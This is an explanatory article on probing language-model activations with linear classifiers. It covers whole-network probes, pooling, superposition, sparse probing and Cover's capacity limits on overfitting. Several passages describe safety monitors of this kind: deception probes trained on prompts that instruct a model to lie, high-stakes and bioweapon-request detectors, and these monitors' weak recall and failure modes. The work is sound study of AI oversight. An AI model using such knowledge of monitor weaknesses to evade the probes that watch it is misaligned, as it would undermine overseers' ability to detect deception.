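# Probing a whole network's activations with one classifier

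## Neurons, layers and probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes the internal activations of a neural network and predicts a labelled property, such as whether a statement is true or whether a user's request could lead to serious harm. The network stays frozen, so training changes only the probe's weights. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples, the activations carry some information about it. Most probes take the activations of one layer, and much research on neurons tests one neuron at a time. A whole-network probe joins the activations of every layer into a single vector and learns one set of weights over it.

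Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image-recognition networks by fitting a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the categories became easier to separate with depth. The probes' error on validation images fell from 0.99 at the raw image to 0.31 at the last block, with almost no increases between layers. Most probes still take a single layer as input.

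### Activations and neurons

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. A unit in a layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. The number it outputs for a given input is its activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy case with incoming activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has the total 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The function here is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the unit's activation is 0.666. Another unit in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, has a negative total, so its activation is zero. The layer's three units give the activation vector (0.67, 1.57, 0). A different input would give a different vector with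 the same weights.

Modern language models are transformers, whose layers have a more particular structure. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. From there on it keeps one running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the residual vector after layer i as

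rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the output of the attention block, mᵢ the output of the feed-forward block, and r₀ the embedding. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

The word "neuron" has two uses in this literature. The feed-forward block expands the residual vector into a longer vector of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream. Feucht and Bau call these hidden units neurons, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the word for them. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) instead applies it to the coordinates of the residual stream. In the broad sense, a neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector, so writers need to specify which vector they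 mean.

Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the entire residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. In theory, then, a single residual coordinate is an arbitrary axis. Hidden units form a privileged basis, meaning that they can't be rotated in this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change the result. When Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of coordinates that accounts for how a model matches verbs to subjects, they needed about a hundred times fewer hidden units than coordinates of the feed-forward output. They suspect that the privileged basis explains this difference.

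Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that trained models do not fully match the theory, because their individual residual coordinates do have special significance. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because Adam rescales its steps separately for each coordinate.

### Training a linear probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe a complete procedure for probing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of an open model from Meta. To train a probe that detects deception, they placed each of 306 true statements in two conversations, identical except for an opening instruction that describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. The statement appears as the assistant's reply, with its last five words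 cut off so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. They ran the model on both versions and kept only the activations at the tokens of the unfinished statement. A probe that also used the instruction's tokens could succeed just by detecting the word that gives the label.

The fit comes next. Bajwa and Poesio rescale every coordinate to mean zero and unit variance, so that none counts for more merely because its numbers are larger, and then fit a logistic regression. The probe has one weight for each coordinate of the activation vector h, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. Its score for an example is

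w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability p that the example has the property. A score of zero gives p = 0.5. Fitting means finding the w and b that make p high on positive examples and low on negative ones. More exactly, the fit minimises a loss that averages −log p for each positive example and −log(1 − p) for each negative one. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Bajwa and Poesio add regularisation, a penalty on the weights that limits how closely the probe can fit the training examples. Theirs is the L2 kind, which grows with the sum of the squared weights.

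A classifier with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Researchers therefore test it on held-out data, which are labelled examples not used in training or in any choice along the way. Bajwa and Poesio hold out 20 per cent of their facts. Researchers who also have to choose a layer or a penalty strength need a third portion, because if they pick whatever scores best on the test examples, those examples are no longer held out. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, divide their question-answering datasets 60/20/20. They use the middle portion, the validation set, for such choices and the last for the final score.

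Held-out examples from the same source as the training data share its quirks. Bajwa and Poesio's held-out facts all use the same template as their training facts, so a probe could do well on them by detecting something that only correlates with deception in that template. For this reason, they base their conclusions on separate datasets, including 742 role-play examples in which characters have an incentive to lie.

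The simplest measure to report is accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. Accuracy depends on a threshold, the score above which the answer counts as yes, and a threshold that works well on one dataset may work badly on another. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

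Suppose two deceptive examples score 2.1 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 1.0 and −0.5. There are four ways to pair a deceptive example with an honest one, and the deceptive example scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. With the threshold at zero, accuracy is also 75 per cent. A change of dataset might add 3 to every score. The AUROC would stay at 0.75, but all four examples would lie above zero, so accuracy would drop to 50 per cent.

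AUROC can also mislead, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations in which a model's answer could do real damage. Their best design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data. On the test data, their best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes conversations at a threshold that raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

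### One vector from many tokens

A transformer has an activation vector at every token position, but a logistic regression needs one vector per example. For a text of S tokens and a residual stream of width D, one layer produces S × D numbers, which pooling reduces to D. Last-token pooling keeps only the vector at the final position. In these models, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the final position can draw on the whole text. Mean pooling averages the vectors over all positions. Because the score is linear, scoring the average vector gives the same number as averaging the scores of all the tokens.

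Whether last-token or mean pooling works better depends on the property being detected. McKenzie and colleagues found last-token pooling consistently poor and mean pooling among the best, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on everything in it. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for prompts that seek help with biological weapons, and their mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier model they tried. The dangerous passage may be a small fraction of a long prompt, so averaging dilutes its signal. They got better results by appending a request to judge whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and probing the last token of that request.

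A probe can also learn how to pool. In an attention probe, a trained vector assigns each token a weight, and the classifier receives the weighted average. The choice of pooling method affects results enough that comparing one layer with many layers means little unless both probes pool in the same way.

### From one neuron to the whole network

McKenzie and colleagues' probes are single-layer probes. They take the residual stream at layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, a layer that the researchers chose by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the training data and scoring on the rest. The whole-network vector does away with that choice. For a model with L layers, Bakker and Louizos define it as

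g(x) = concat(h₀(x), h₁(x), …, h_(L−1)(x))

where each h is the residual-stream activation of one layer for the input x, and concat joins the vectors end to end. A logistic regression on g(x) is a whole-network probe, with one weight for every coordinate of every layer and a single score at the end. A layer ensemble is a different thing: there, separate probes on several layers each give a score, and a later step combines the scores.

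Bakker and Louizos train their main classifier on the angles between g(x) and the whole-network vectors of a few hundred reference examples, rather than on g(x) itself. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about whole-network probes. The list of angles has the same length for every model, so a probe trained on one model can run on another with a different width and depth.

Probes are also commonly trained on only part of a layer. Feucht and Bau describe sparse probes, which Wes Gurnee and coauthors restricted to k neurons at a time. With k = 1, the method searches for a single neuron that tracks a property. It found neurons in the middle layers of language models that respond to, for example, Python code.

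Arora and colleagues, Bajwa and Poesio, and Bakker and Louizos all study a version of Llama-3.1-8B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) lists 32 layers for this model, a residual stream of width 4,096, and 14,336 hidden units in each feed-forward block.

| Input to the classifier | Numbers per token position |
|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 |
| A chosen handful | k |
| One layer, residual stream | 4,096 |
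| One layer, feed-forward neurons | 14,336 |
| Five layers, residual stream | 20,480 |
| All 32 layers, residual stream | 131,072 |
| All 32 layers, feed-forward neurons | 458,752 |

*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same total of 458,752 feed-forward neurons for the chat version. It also lists 131,072 "attention query" neurons. These are different units from the residual activations, and the totals match only because the model's attention heads have a combined width of 4,096, the same as the residual stream. Some counts of the residual stream include one more layer. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* reports 33 layers for this model, which fits a count that includes the embedding r₀ and would bring the total to 135,168. All these figures are for one token position. One of Bajwa and Poesio's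 deception prompts has 56 tokens, so without pooling its residual activations would come to more than seven million numbers.

A property may show in one neuron, only in a combination of neurons within a layer, or only in a combination that spans layers. A classifier can only use the activations in its input, so the choice of input limits which properties it can detect. A longer input can also make the results less trustworthy. Alain and Bengio warned in 2016 that a probe with too many features may overfit, that is, match its training examples by accident. Bajwa and Poesio's 306 facts make 612 labelled examples, while a whole-network probe on the same model has 131,072 weights. Two further questions are whether a large weight on a neuron shows that the neuron carries the property, and whether the network itself uses the property.

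## How a classifier reads combinations of neurons

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, so it can separate two classes that look almost the same in each neuron alone. It can add up many weak signals, or use one neuron to cancel noise in another. But there are some combinations that no weighted sum can detect, however many neurons it covers. Three small cases with invented numbers illustrate this, building on examples from Guyon and Elisseeff's *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (2003), a survey of methods for choosing a classifier's inputs.

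### Illustration: pooling weak signals

Suppose each of m neurons is slightly more active, on average, in texts with some property than in texts without it. A neuron's noise is its variation among texts of the same class. The averages for the two classes differ by d standard deviations of this noise, and the noise of any two neurons has correlation r. Since the neurons are interchangeable, the best linear probe weights them equally, in effect adding up their activations.

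In units of one neuron's standard deviation, the class averages of the sum lie m·d apart. The variance of the sum is m + m(m − 1)r, because each neuron contributes 1 and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes r. Dividing the squared gap by the variance gives the squared separation of the probe's scores:

D² = m·d² / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For d = 0.2 this gives:

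| Neurons | AUROC, independent noise | AUROC, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With independent noise, a hundred neurons that are each barely better than chance make a good classifier. A correlation of only 0.1 between the neurons' noise removes most of the gain, because shared noise does not average out. As the number of neurons m grows, D² approaches d²/r, which is 0.4 here, so even an unlimited number of these correlated neurons does no better than ten independent ones. Neurons in one network respond to many of the same things, such as a text's topic and length, so a whole-network vector with 131,072 coordinates may hold far fewer than 131,072 independent signals.

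Guyon and Elisseeff show the same effect with two variables that seem redundant. Averaging the variables improves the separation between classes by a factor of √2 if their noise is independent. If the noise is perfectly correlated, the second variable adds nothing.

The formula assumes that all the neurons shift in the same direction. If 50 of the 100 correlated neurons are more active when the property is present and the other 50 are less active, the probe can give the two groups opposite signs. The shared noise then cancels in the sum, and the AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.93. So correlated noise can also help a probe when the signal shifts the neurons in a different pattern from the noise.

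### Illustration: cancelling noise

Suppose neuron A carries a signal plus noise, and neuron B carries only the same noise. The signal is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Alone, neuron A has an AUROC of about 0.56, and neuron B does no better than chance.

If a positive example has a noise value of 7, A is 8 and B is 7. If a negative example has a noise value of 9, both neurons are 9. Ranking the examples by A alone wrongly puts the negative one higher. But A − B is 1 for every positive example and 0 for every negative one, so a probe with weight +1 on A and −1 on B has an AUROC of 1.

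Real neurons are unlikely to share their noise so exactly. If B has noise of its own with a standard deviation of 0.5, A − B still has an AUROC of about 0.92. The two neurons then do as well as the hundred independent ones in the previous case, even though B is useless by itself and gets a large weight only because it shares A's noise.

Guyon and Elisseeff use a similar example to warn against scoring each variable separately and discarding the weak ones before training a joint classifier. Researchers often do this when they have many more variables than examples. It guards against overfitting, but it would discard neuron B.

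### Illustration: exclusive-or

Suppose two neurons, x and y, are each either 0 or 1, and the property is present when exactly one of them is 1, a relation called exclusive-or. If all four combinations are equally common, each neuron is 1 in half of the positive examples and half of the negative ones, so neither neuron alone helps predict the property.

A weighted sum of x and y can't separate the positive cases from the negative ones. To classify the positive cases correctly, a linear probe would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. For the negative cases, it would need b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. No choice of weights and bias satisfies both, and every weighted sum of x and y has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

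More neurons help a linear probe only if one of them, or several together, already supply the missing combination. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, point out that a single hidden unit can compute "x and y" as ReLU(x + y − 1). Call that unit's activation a. A linear probe that reads all three neurons can use the score x + y − 2a with a threshold of 0.5:

| x | y | a | Score x + y − 2a | Property present |
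|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

If no neuron supplies the combination, the researcher needs a nonlinear probe, such as a small network with hidden units. But this probe may compute the combination itself. Gurnee and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which GPT-3 is the probe and receives only the token embeddings. Such a probe could detect almost any property of the text, whether or not the network under study represents it.

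Linear probes have a milder version of the problem. In another example from Gurnee and colleagues, a network represents "red" and "triangle" separately. A linear probe that adds the two can detect red triangles even if the network never combines them.

A linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose a different label from the one the network represents. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello and could recover the state of the board only with nonlinear probes. Neel Nanda later found a linear representation. The network represented whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, while the earlier probes had been trained to predict whether it was black or white. Whether a piece is black is an exclusive-or of "it belongs to the player about to move" and "white is about to move", so a linear probe could fail on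 colour even when both facts were easy to read.

### Superposition and neurons with several meanings

Superposition is one reason to expect that a classifier will need to read neurons jointly in real networks. It means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise, and they argue that language models must represent far more features than they have neurons. For example, GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and probably has information about more people than that.

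Gurnee and colleagues show how two dimensions can hold n features in superposition. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions are evenly spaced around a circle of radius α. Each feature's score is computed by taking the dot product of the activation vector and that feature's direction, adding a constant b, as in a linear probe, and applying ReLU. For five features, α² = 1.447 and b = −0.447. When one feature is present, its own score is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The features on either side of it score 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the two on the far side get negative values, which ReLU turns into 0. Two coordinates are therefore enough to identify which of the five features is present.

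This works only while one feature is present at a time. If the features at positions 1 and 3 occur together, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, and each of them gets a score of 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which becomes zero. The feature at position 2, between them, gets 0.447 although it is absent. Such errors are called interference. Superposition is therefore most useful for features that rarely or never occur together. Word pairs are ideal because a text can't have "social security" and "prime factors" in the same place.

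The construction describes how a network could store features in the residual stream. Hidden units also have to compute features, and Gurnee and colleagues caution that researchers understand superposition less well in these units. But if a layer has more features than neurons, its neurons must respond to more than one feature on average. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to only one feature is called monosemantic.

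*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) collects examples that Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet-50. One neuron near the end of the network was highly active for lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. A network with three dimensions could represent "noun", "singular" and "animal", each along its own axis. If the space were rotated so that every neuron responded to all three, there would still be no superposition, because the network would have as many dimensions as features. A linear probe would read each concept equally well before and after the rotation, while a search for a single neuron for each concept would succeed only before it.

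It is also hard to decide what counts as unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues would call a neuron polysemantic if it responded to dice and poetry, but not if it responded to knives, forks and spoons, and they admit the distinction is subjective. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) shows how this can distort measurements. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, many of the neurons that standard measures flag as polysemantic detect a particular word. If the word has two senses, the neuron seems to have two meanings. Of the neurons that detected a word's form, 67.3 per cent responded alike to its different senses, and only 0.1 per cent were selective for one sense.

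The same study trained logistic-regression probes on groups of neurons to tell the senses apart. Accuracy was 91.1 per cent for neurons selective for a sense, 68.9 per cent for randomly chosen neurons and 41.9 per cent, near chance, for neurons whose activity did not vary with the sense. The selective neurons were already known to distinguish senses, so their high score was expected. The low score is more informative because it shows that a classifier gains little from reading many neurons together if none of them varies with the property.

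### Sparse probing with k neurons

To find out how many neurons a feature needs, Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes, which read at most k neurons, and raised k to see how much the extra neurons helped. They tested more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people, on the hidden units of seven open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

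Choosing the neurons is the hard part because there are so many combinations. A layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 hidden units, which make about 134 million possible pairs, and the number of subsets grows rapidly with their size, k. Gurnee and colleagues compared several selection methods. The simplest ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations in the two classes. Another trains a probe on many neurons with an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. It then keeps the neurons with the largest weights. Dalvi and colleagues had earlier used such weights to study grammatical categories. A third method searches for the provably best subset, with a time limit of one minute. For every method, Gurnee and colleagues retrained a probe on the chosen neurons and tested it on new examples.

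They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged examples that really are positive, with recall R, the share of positive examples that the probe flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The averages over all models and features were:

| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
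| Largest weights under an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Search for the best subset | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

A probe using the best single neuron achieved most of the performance of a probe using eight. Probes using randomly chosen neurons started with much lower scores and gained more from each added neuron, as expected if many neurons carry a little information about each feature. Ranking neurons individually worked best for selecting one neuron, but methods that considered neurons jointly were slightly better by the time four were selected. Gurnee and colleagues took each probe's score from its best layer, so all of these scores are somewhat inflated.

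The figures may also understate what combinations of neurons can do. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer whose average activations differed most between the classes, and only 50 for the best-subset search. A neuron that only cancels noise, like neuron B, has no such difference, so this step would usually remove it. The results are therefore better evidence about pooling signals than about cancelling noise.

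#### Features that one neuron can show

The clearest single-neuron features described the context of a whole passage. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that was active almost only in French text, and another that was active on the word "return" only when it appeared in code written in Go. To check whether the models used these neurons, the researchers ablated them one at a time, setting the neuron to zero throughout a text. Ablating the French neuron in the smallest model raised the prediction loss on French text by 8 per cent, but ablating one in the largest model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, raised it by only 0.2 per cent.

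A high score doesn't show that a neuron has only one meaning. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of its activations in ordinary text. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test set to affect the score. Gurnee and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that any neuron is monosemantic, because the neuron may also respond to something too rare to appear in any sample.

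#### Features that need several neurons

Word pairs such as "social security" gave the best evidence of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 pairs that mean something different from their separate words. For each pair, they found many neurons in the early layers that distinguished it almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. In a much larger sample of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

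Three neurons all responded to "social security". Each also responded to other phrases, some of them even more strongly, but the three had few of those phrases in common. The sum of their activations was therefore high for "social security" and lower for nearly everything else, which separated the phrase almost perfectly from other text. This is the same idea as pooling weak signals. The neurons' other meanings act as noise, and summing works because those meanings are nearly independent.

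Other features needed far more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had hoped to find a neuron for falsehood, using a dataset of true and false completions of factual statements. Probes with few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90 per cent in the best layer. They suspect the probe was detecting signs that a completion was unexpected, rather than a representation of truth. If they applied their usual filter here too, the probe could not have used more than 1,024 neurons, so that number may reflect their method more than the feature.

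#### What a rising score can mean

When accuracy rises with k, the cause may be superposition, but the property may also be a combination of simpler features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player". Neurons for living people, women and soccer players would together identify this property well, even without superposition, though each would do poorly alone. A broad feature such as "athlete" might instead be spread over neurons for different sports. Researchers can recognise that case by checking which neurons are active together, since only one should respond to each athlete. This check does not distinguish superposition from a combination like the soccer player.

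The smallest k that works may be lower than the number of neurons that carry the feature. If several neurons provide the same information, a sparse probe can use one and ignore the others.

### Newer evidence on how many neurons a concept needs

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the experiment on current models, using 113 classification tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on topics such as sentiment, code, toxicity and factual recall. A neuron in these models can have a large positive or a large negative activation, often with different meanings, so they count each neuron as two. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean AUROC was 0.883 with one neuron, 0.908 with four and 0.925 with sixteen. They chose the best layer for each task by its test score, so these numbers are also optimistic. As in 2023, one neuron gave most of the performance,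 and adding more brought small, steady gains.

The study focused mainly on transcoders, which are learned replacements for feed-forward blocks. A transcoder has many more units than the block it replaces, but only a few are active at a time. Researchers train transcoders hoping that each unit will have a single meaning. On the 113 tasks, ordinary neurons matched or beat transcoder units in every model tested. Arora and colleagues had similarly found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with hidden units as with sparse autoencoders, another kind of learned replacement. Both results are evidence against the view that individual neurons mix too many meanings to be useful.

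Word pairs were the exception. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of them in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Probes on its first layer had a mean AUROC of 0.891 with one neuron and 0.991 with eight. The text that most strongly activated each chosen neuron almost never contained the target pair, whereas for transcoder units it did in 75.6 per cent of cases. The probes could succeed without a dedicated neuron because they only had to distinguish the pair from phrases that contained one of its words. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that a sparse probe can be highly accurate even if the chosen neuron does not represent the concept.

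If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, a model with more neurons should have more of them devoted to single word pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski report preliminary evidence for this from Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. It divides its feed-forward units into groups and runs only a few groups for each token. Each layer has about 90,000 units in these groups, compared with 10,240 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. In 20.1 per cent of cases, the example that most strongly activated the chosen neuron contained the target pair.

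When Shabalin and Piotrowski considered only the strongest activations, they also found that neurons looked about as easy to interpret as transcoder units. Over a wider range of activations, the neurons' meanings became more mixed. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sorting a neuron's activations into groups and describing each group separately. The resulting descriptions matched the neuron's behaviour better than those from methods that describe a neuron in a single pass.

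A polysemantic neuron responds to several things, and the activity of other neurons can help show which one is present. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer become active, none of them specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder units that combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. A linear probe could also learn such a combination if its training examples included enough of the other things those neurons respond to.

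A model can use more neurons for a task than a probe needs to read a related property. A probe for a simple property may need only one neuron from a group that the model uses together. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder units that matched these neurons, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

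Combinations are also harder to name than single neurons. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined pairs of units in sparse autoencoders and the tokens on which both were active. These joint activations could pick out concepts that neither unit represented alone. Each shared set of tokens was then given a written description, which was used to search for the matching part of the network. In 24 of 37 cases, the search led to a third unit that was active on a much broader set of tokens. The search for "farming terms", for example, led to a unit for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese. A classifier can therefore read a combination correctly even when a person's description of it is wrong.

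Both sparse-probing studies chose all k neurons from a single layer. Gurnee and colleagues write that models almost certainly spread features over several layers as well, but they left this for future work.

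## Overfitting when neurons outnumber examples

A linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Its training accuracy then gives no information about the network. The exact limits come from counting the ways a hyperplane can divide a set of points. A hyperplane is the flat boundary where a linear probe's score is zero, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The count is named after the information theorist Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965. He had already set it out for the US Air Force in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), where he noted that the usual proof goes back to the geometer Schläfli.

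### Cover's count

Suppose a researcher has n examples, so there are 2ⁿ ways to label each one positive or negative. Assume the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to d + 1 points on a hyperplane. The number of labellings that a probe with d weights and a constant can separate is

S(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

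where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. He counts only hyperplanes through the origin, so a probe with a constant has one extra dimension in his version. Take a labelling of the first n points that some hyperplane separates. If one of its separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so S(n, d−1) labellings extend in two ways:

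S(n+1, d) = S(n, d) + S(n, d−1)

In the plane, a line can separate all 8 labellings of three points. With four points, it can separate 8 + 6 = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two it cannot separate are those that put each pair of opposite corners in its own class, which is the exclusive-or problem again. With six points, a line can separate 32 of the 64 labellings.

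Dividing the formula by 2ⁿ gives the share of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If n is at most d + 1, there can't be more than d heads, so every labelling is separable. At n = 2(d + 1), exactly half are separable. When d is large, the share drops abruptly from nearly all to almost none around this point, because the proportion of heads in thousands of tosses is almost always close to a half. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two examples per weight.

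| Input to the probe | Fits every labelling up to | Fits half of all labellings at |
|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons | 17 examples | 34 examples |
| One layer, 4,096 coordinates | 4,097 examples | 8,194 examples |
| All 32 layers, 131,072 coordinates | 131,073 examples | 262,146 examples |

Probing studies often have around 600 labelled examples. With so few, a probe on one layer can already fit random labels perfectly, as can a whole-network probe, so perfect training accuracy is worthless as evidence in both cases. Joining the layers makes this problem worse only for datasets of roughly 8,000 to 262,000 examples, where a whole-network probe can still fit random labels perfectly but a one-layer probe cannot.

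Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They show that the rank of the data, meaning the number of linearly independent vectors among them, then replaces the number of coordinates as an upper limit. If one layer exactly copied another, joining the two would double the coordinates without raising the rank, so the probe could separate no more labellings than before. The figure of 131,072 is therefore a maximum. But a low rank protects a probe trained on 600 examples from overfitting only if it is well below 600, and even slight differences between texts can make their activation vectors linearly independent.

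### What happens to the fit

Without a penalty on the weights, logistic regression has no best-fitting probe when the training data are separable. If some w and b classify every training example correctly, doubling both makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. Doubling them again lowers it further, so the loss never reaches a minimum, and the software returns whatever weights it had when it stopped.

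Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when a best fit exists for normally distributed inputs. With balanced random labels, the limit is the same as Cover's, so a best fit exists if there are fewer than half as many weights as examples. The limit is stricter if the labels depend on the inputs, which makes the classes easier to separate, or if one class is rare. When 90 per cent of random labels are the same, the ratio of weights to examples must stay below 0.255. For one layer of 4,096 coordinates, that means about 16,000 examples rather than 8,192. In simulations with 4,000 examples, the best fit always existed below a ratio of 0.24 and never above 0.28.

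Cover also asked whether the training examples determine the label of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training data put it on opposite sides. When there are no more examples than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, whether the training labels are real or random. So for any new text, a researcher with 600 examples and one layer could find two probes with perfect training accuracy, one that classifies the text as deceptive and one that classifies it as honest.

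Ambiguity declines slowly with more data. When labels are random and there are many dimensions, the ambiguous share of new points is about 1/(β − 1), where β is the number of examples per weight and is above 2. At ten examples per weight, one new point in nine is still ambiguous. Ten examples per weight would take about 41,000 texts for one layer and 1.3 million for the whole network.

Cover noted that his analysis did not consider that examples of the same category may cluster together, or that training methods may place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between the classes. Both help explain why probes can succeed on new data.

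### Why held-out performance can still be good

A ridge penalty, also called an L2 penalty, adds λ(w₁² + w₂² + …) to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. It gives the fit a unique solution even on separable data, and that solution has a simple form.

Split the weight vector w into two parts, one that is a combination of the training vectors x₁, …, xₙ and one at right angles to all of them. The second part has no effect on any training score, but it adds to the penalty, so the best solution doesn't include it. Therefore

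w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

and the score for a new example x is

α₁(x₁·x) + α₂(x₂·x) + … + αₙ(xₙ·x) + b

The fit has only n coefficients to choose, however long the vectors are, and the activations enter only through inner products. An inner product measures how similar two activation vectors are, taking their lengths into account. For whole-network vectors, it is the sum of the layers' inner products:

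g(x)·g(x′) = h₀(x)·h₀(x′) + h₁(x)·h₁(x′) + … + h_(L−1)(x)·h_(L−1)(x′)

A researcher could fit a whole-network ridge probe on 600 texts by adding up 32 tables of 600 × 600 inner products, one per layer, without concatenating the layers' activations. The probe, which has 131,072 weights, therefore scores a new text by its similarity to the training texts, summed over layers. It does well if texts with the same label have similar activations.

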